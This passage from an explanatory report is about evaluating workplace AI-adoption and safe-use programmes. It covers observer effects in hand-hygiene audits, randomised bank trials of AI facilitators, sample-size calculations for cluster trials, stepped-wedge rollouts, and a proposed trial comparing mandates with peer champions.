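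A client, regulator or board member usually sees only the dashboard. They can ask what the figure was before the programme began, who is left out of the percentage, and whether the people who collected it gain from a good result. It is better still to ask for something the employer couldn't have prepared in advance, such as 50 documents drawn at random from last month's work with their sources attached. If the employer can't produce the sources, that suggests the programme hasn't worked.

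### Behaving better when watched

People are often more careful when they think someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Hospitals have measured it unusually well because electronic counters can record hand cleaning when no observer is there.

For *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (2022), Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues fitted sensors in two intensive care rooms in São Paulo. In the second half of 2020, doctors also watched the rooms for up to 15 minutes a day.

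| Who was counting | Occasions for hand cleaning | Share on which staff cleaned their hands |
|---|---|---|
| A human observer | 484 | 64.7% |
| The sensors, while the observer was there | 490 | 70.6% |
| The sensors, with no observer | 26,421 | 40.3% |

The two methods roughly agreed when they covered the same minutes, so most of the 24-point gap probably comes from the observer's presence. The observers were doctors in uniform who, as far as they knew, never gave away what they were doing, so even an unexplained visitor may be enough to change what staff do. But the sensors had frequent technical trouble, and the sample was small, with two rooms in one hospital during the pandemic. Casaroto and colleagues also cite a 2009 quality-improvement study in which hospitals reported 85% from direct observation, while more accurate methods gave 48%.

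The effect of being observed is very local and brief. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) reports that staff used hallway dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight. Use inside patients' rooms did not change significantly. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues recorded about two and a half times as much hand cleaning in the room nearest the auditor, but the increase lasted no more than an hour after the auditor left.

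Watching staff can spoil a comparison of before and after because it doesn't always change their behaviour by the same amount. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites gaps of 7 to 34 points between open and secret observation, so an employer can't just subtract a standard allowance. Suppose unwatched hand cleaning rises from 40% to 55%, while watched hand cleaning, which was already high, rises from 80% to 85%. The auditor will report a gain of five points instead of 15. An audit can also overstate the gain if a programme mainly teaches staff to recognise the auditor.

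The approved AI tool's stored prompts are the closest equivalent to the dispenser counter because they cover every day, not just the day of the inspection. However, they don't cover any other AI tools staff use.

Visible monitoring can also make people use AI less when they ought to use it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, and told them that an evaluator's opinion would help decide who got more work. Some were told that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and others that the evaluator would also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI's. The second group changed answers to match the AI's 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% in the first group, and their accuracy was 76.4% rather than 79.1%. Sorting images is very different from drafting a client letter, but the finding is probably general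 enough to act on. The employer should report its samples by team and never use them to rate one person's reliance on AI. It should also monitor teams inside and outside the programme in the same way, so that any effect of monitoring is about equal in both.

### A fair test in a bank

Good measures show whether something changed, but to tell whether the programme caused the change, the employer also needs to measure similar teams that didn't get it. *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations* (Castro et al., 2026) describes a trial, registered in July 2026, that is a good model.

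The trial is in a commercial bank with 80 branches, 40 of which are getting a new AI tool for assessing loan applications, along with the standard training. The researchers sort these branches into 20 pairs of similar branches, and a lottery decides which branch in each pair also gets one or more facilitators. Facilitators are employees whose job is to encourage colleagues to use the tool, solve their problems with it and pass on what others have learned. The trial began in September 2026 and runs to the end of 2027, so there are no results yet. The other 40 branches may join later on the same terms.

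Only the facilitator differs between the two groups, so the bank won't mistake the tool's effect for the facilitator's. The lottery also deals with the problem that made the Microsoft figures hard to interpret, since branches that would have been keen anyway are as likely to land in one group as the other. Assigning whole branches stops a facilitator from helping someone at the next desk who is supposed to be in the comparison group. The researchers will look at the quality of loan officers' decisions as well as how much they use the tool.

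In *Moving Laggards*, Alfaro et al. (2026) planned a different design for a trial at one of Europe's largest banks, assigning about 10,000 employees individually to emails encouraging AI use, short training sessions, both or neither. Individual assignment gives much more precise results, but emails are easy to forward, so some of their effect may leak into the other groups. The main measure is the number of messages that staff send to OpenAI's tools. Some of the researchers work for OpenAI, and staff at the Chinese company padded their message counts. However, the plan to measure use again in weeks five to eight, after the emails and training have stopped, is worth borrowing.

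The branch trial also has gaps. Its public entry names the outcomes but doesn't define how the researchers will score them, so they could later choose the most flattering version. The bank picks facilitators for being helpful and good with technology, and the other branches presumably have similar people who will help without a title. The trial will therefore measure the effect of appointing facilitators, which may be smaller than the effect of the help they give. An employer could learn more by identifying the likely facilitator in every branch before the draw, much as the Malawi researchers identified their "shadow" farmers. It would also need to measure safety, since the trial's outcomes don't cover personal accounts or the reporting of failures.

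### How many branches a trial needs

People in the same branch share a manager and a local market and pick up each other's habits, so a researcher learns less from asking 50 of them than from asking 50 strangers. The within-branch correlation measures how alike they are. At 0 they are no more alike than strangers, and at 1 everyone in a branch does the same thing, so the whole branch counts as one person.

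The design effect is the number by which the researcher must divide the headcount to allow for this. For branches of equal size it is

1 + (staff per branch − 1) × correlation.

The bank's entry doesn't give staff numbers, so we assume 50 staff in each branch and a correlation of 0.05 between the outcomes of staff in the same branch. The design effect is then 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 2,000 staff in 40 branches are equivalent to about 580 independent staff, or 290 in each group.

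If half the staff follow a safe practice without a facilitator, chance alone will typically make the two groups differ by √(0.25/290 + 0.25/290), or about 4.2 percentage points. For a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 times as large, or 12 points.

| Design | Design effect | Staff count as | Smallest gain the trial would reliably detect |
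|---|---|---|---|
| 40 branches of 50, correlation 0.05 | 3.45 | 580 | 12 points |
| 40 branches of 100, correlation 0.05 | 5.95 | 670 | 11 points |
| 80 branches of 50, correlation 0.05 | 3.45 | 1,160 | 8 points |
| 40 branches of 50, correlation 0.10 | 5.90 | 340 | 15 points |

Doubling the number of branches makes a trial much more sensitive, but doubling the number of staff in each branch hardly helps. In most trials the correlation is a guess, and a cautious researcher will assume a higher one. Berndt et al. (2026) assumed 0.10 in *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption*, which tests rewards for AI use among engineering teams. Pairing similar branches, as the bank's researchers do, can make a trial more sensitive than these figures suggest.

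Twelve points is slightly more than the median gain of 10.8 in the opinion-leader trials. If the bank's facilitators achieved that median gain, a trial with the figures in the first row would fail to detect it about one time in four. If they achieved the seven points that opinion leaders added on top of other help, the trial would fail to detect the gain about three times in five. A disappointing result in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence that facilitators don't work, though it would rule out a very large effect.

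Most employers are much smaller. A firm with ten teams of ten could reliably detect only a gain of about 34 points, and few programmes achieve that. It should still assign teams at random, because that takes little effort and prevents an obvious bias, but it should treat the result as weak evidence. Joining with other firms that use the same measures would be better.

### When every branch must get the programme

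Some employers can't withhold a programme, perhaps because a regulator expects it everywhere or the director has already announced it. They can still run a stepped-wedge trial, or staggered rollout, in which every branch starts without the programme and a lottery decides the order in which groups of branches switch to it. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (2015) presents this design as a practical way to get sound evidence despite political or logistical constraints. Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard (2019), in an article with the same main title, give an example in which ten groups of people switch in five steps, two groups at a time.

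An organisation with 40 branches could start the programme in eight of them every two months. After the second step, 16 branches would have the programme and 24 would be waiting. Suppose errors in sampled documents have by then fallen from 10 per 100 to six in the branches that have started, and from 10 to eight in those still waiting, because the provider released a better model. The evaluators would then credit the programme with a reduction of two errors per 100, not four.

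Comparing branches in the same month matters a great deal because more of them have the programme towards the end than at the start. If the employer compares all the months with the programme and all the months without it, anything that improves over time, including the AI itself, will look like an effect of the programme. Branches that are waiting may also start early on their own, as the waiting English intensive care units seem to have done. If the benefit takes a year to show, an eight-month rollout will finish before anyone can see it. Leaving longer gaps between steps helps, and so does measuring every branch from before the first one starts.

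The lottery separates this from an ordinary phased launch. At the software company, engineers chose when to take up AI, and the early adopters had been producing far more code than their colleagues before they started using it. To deal with this, He and colleagues compared each engineer with their own past, which is sensible but can't rule out that people adopt a tool just as their work is changing for other reasons. An employer that lets keen branches go first will have the same problem, which it could have avoided by choosing the order by lottery.

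### Mandates against peers

No published study seems to have compared a mandate with a peer programme for safe AI use. The bank trial compares having a facilitator with having none, and Berndt et al. compare rewards for individuals with rewards for teams and their managers. Both studies are about getting people to use a tool.

*How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* describes the nearest experiment on compulsion, run at a Chinese online education company. Its sales staff had an AI tool for matching prospective pupils with teachers for trial lessons, but used it for only about 20% of pupils when the choice was theirs. According to CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, the researchers divided 171 of the staff into three groups for three weeks. One group had to use the tool, another couldn't, and the third could choose. Being forced to use the tool raised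 staff's use of it by 15.8 percentage points over the month after the experiment.

The increase was larger among people whose results had improved while they had to use the tool, so they seem to have learned that it worked, not just formed a habit. This is some support for briefly requiring staff to try a good approved tool. It is weaker support for requiring them to check output, because three weeks of compulsory checking might show them only that most answers were fine.

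A trial that settled the question would need to assign branches randomly to four groups. Every branch would get the approved tool, a written policy and a short training session, and would keep any block that protects very sensitive data.

| Group | What it gets in addition |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Nothing |
| Mandate | Compulsory registration of outside tools, a second reader for a sample of AI-assisted work, and discipline for deliberate breaches |
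| Peers | Two trusted colleagues per branch as champions, with training and protected hours |
| Both | The mandate and the champions |

The researchers should measure all four practices before the programme starts, after a year, and again three months after the checks and the champions' hours have stopped. The programme's effect may well differ between practices, so they should name one main measure for each in advance. They should require stronger evidence than usual for each measure, because with four of them there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

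With 80 branches of 50 staff, each of the four groups would have 20 branches. If mandates and champions don't affect each other's results, the researchers can compare the 40 branches that have a mandate with the 40 that don't, and would reliably detect a gain of about eight points. They can do the same for champions. Comparing the mandate group directly with the peer group leaves only 20 branches on each side, so the researchers would reliably detect only a gap of 12 points or more. To detect whether the two together do better or worse than the sum of their separate effects, they would need a discrepancy of about 16 points.

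To detect a seven-point gap between mandates and peers, the trial would need about 110 branches in those two groups, and so about 220 in all. Few employers have that many, but a trade association or a regulator could recruit several firms if the firms agreed on the measures first.
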